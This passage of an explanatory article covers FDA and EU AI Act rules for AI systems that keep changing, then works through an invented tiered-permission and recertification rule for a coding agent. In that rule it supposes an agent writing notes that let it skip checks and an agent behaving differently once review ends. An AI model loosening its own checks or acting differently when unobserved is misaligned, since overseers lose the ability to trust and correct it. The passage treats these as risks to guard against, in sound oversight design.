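For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, with a minimum accuracy set in advance. The maker couldn't use the plan to turn the program into a test for another disease, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance covers both automatic updates and updates that staff install.

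Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the FDA allows planned updates only if manufacturers can demonstrate beforehand that the updates are safe, and they offer their method as a way to do so. In practice, the FDA approves the plan in advance, and the manufacturer later tests each update against it. This process is closer to a release gate than to a mathematical guarantee.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

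Article 15 also requires eliminating or reducing, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A recruitment system could create this kind of feedback loop if managers mostly interviewed the applicants it ranked highly, and it then learned from which applicants they hired.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Ordinary coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

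Both laws depend on describing a system's future changes in advance. This suits a stroke detector, which has one job and a clear measure of success. It is harder for an agent that picks up unwritten norms, because nobody can list those norms beforehand. A narrow description would cover few of the agent's changes, while a broad one could exempt almost any change.

### A permission rule for the coding agent

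A company could still write a small plan of this kind for its own agent. Suppose the coding agent has three tiers of permission. At tier 1, an engineer reviews every change. At tier 2, the agent merges small changes itself. At tier 3, it can also change the production database. The company wants 95 per cent confidence that the agent causes at most one serious failure in 1,000 small changes. The rule below is invented, but its numbers follow from those choices.

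| Event | What happens to the agent's tier | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds a note telling it to ask more often | It stays the same | Nothing to restore |
| The agent adds a note that lets it skip a check | It drops to tier 1 for the work the note covers | A reviewer removes or narrows the note, and the agent passes the tests for that work |
| The provider changes the weights | It drops to tier 1 for all work | 3,000 clean small changes restore tier 2 |
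| The agent causes a serious failure | It drops to tier 1 for all work | A repair, then at least 3,000 more clean small changes for tier 2 |

The agent's trust level can drop automatically, but raising it also requires a manager's signature. The company doesn't install a new version if it fails an essential test that the current one passes, such as refusing to delete customer records. Once a month, the company compares the agent and its accumulated notes with a fixed early snapshot, in case many harmless-looking notes have together changed its behavior.

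The figure of 3,000 comes from the zero-failure rule and assumes that reviewers notice every serious failure. If they catch only three quarters of the faults planted to test them, the agent needs 4,000 clean changes. The agent's instructions shouldn't mention the review, or it may behave differently when the review ends.

The rule gives a new version no credit for the old version's record. Under Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' formula, which counts part of that record, 830 clean changes would be enough if the company were 90 per cent confident that the new version was at least as safe as the old and had reason to expect a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The rule doesn't use the formula because its main assumption is hard to justify after retraining.

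Suppose the agent then has a serious failure on its 1,200th change. With one failure on record, the agent needs about 4,750 changes in total to support the same limit, so it needs another 3,550 clean ones after the repair. If the failure had come later, this calculation could have required fewer than 3,000 more, which is why the table sets a minimum.

Tier 3 needs its own count. If database changes made up 0.8 per cent of the agent's work, it would take 375,000 tasks to collect 3,000 of them. The company could instead have the agent write 300 database changes for an engineer to run. If all 300 were clean, that would support an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. This is too high for anything irreversible, so an engineer should keep approving deletions.

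Under this rule, the more often an agent is updated, the less time it can spend above tier 1. If the agent makes *r* small changes a day, needs *n* clean ones to leave tier 1 and gets new weights every *T* days, the share of its time it can spend above tier 1 is at most 1 − *n*/(*r* × *T*). For example, an agent that makes 100 changes a day and needs 3,000 clean ones takes at least 30 days to leave tier 1. If it is updated every 90 days, it can spend up to two thirds of its time above tier 1. If it is updated every 30 days, or as often as every five hours, it never leaves tier 1.

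The company can avoid the interruption by leaving the old snapshot at tier 2 while the new one works through its 3,000 changes under review. Reviewing those changes at five minutes each still takes 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one engineer's time, so the company should probably skip any update that isn't worth that much time.
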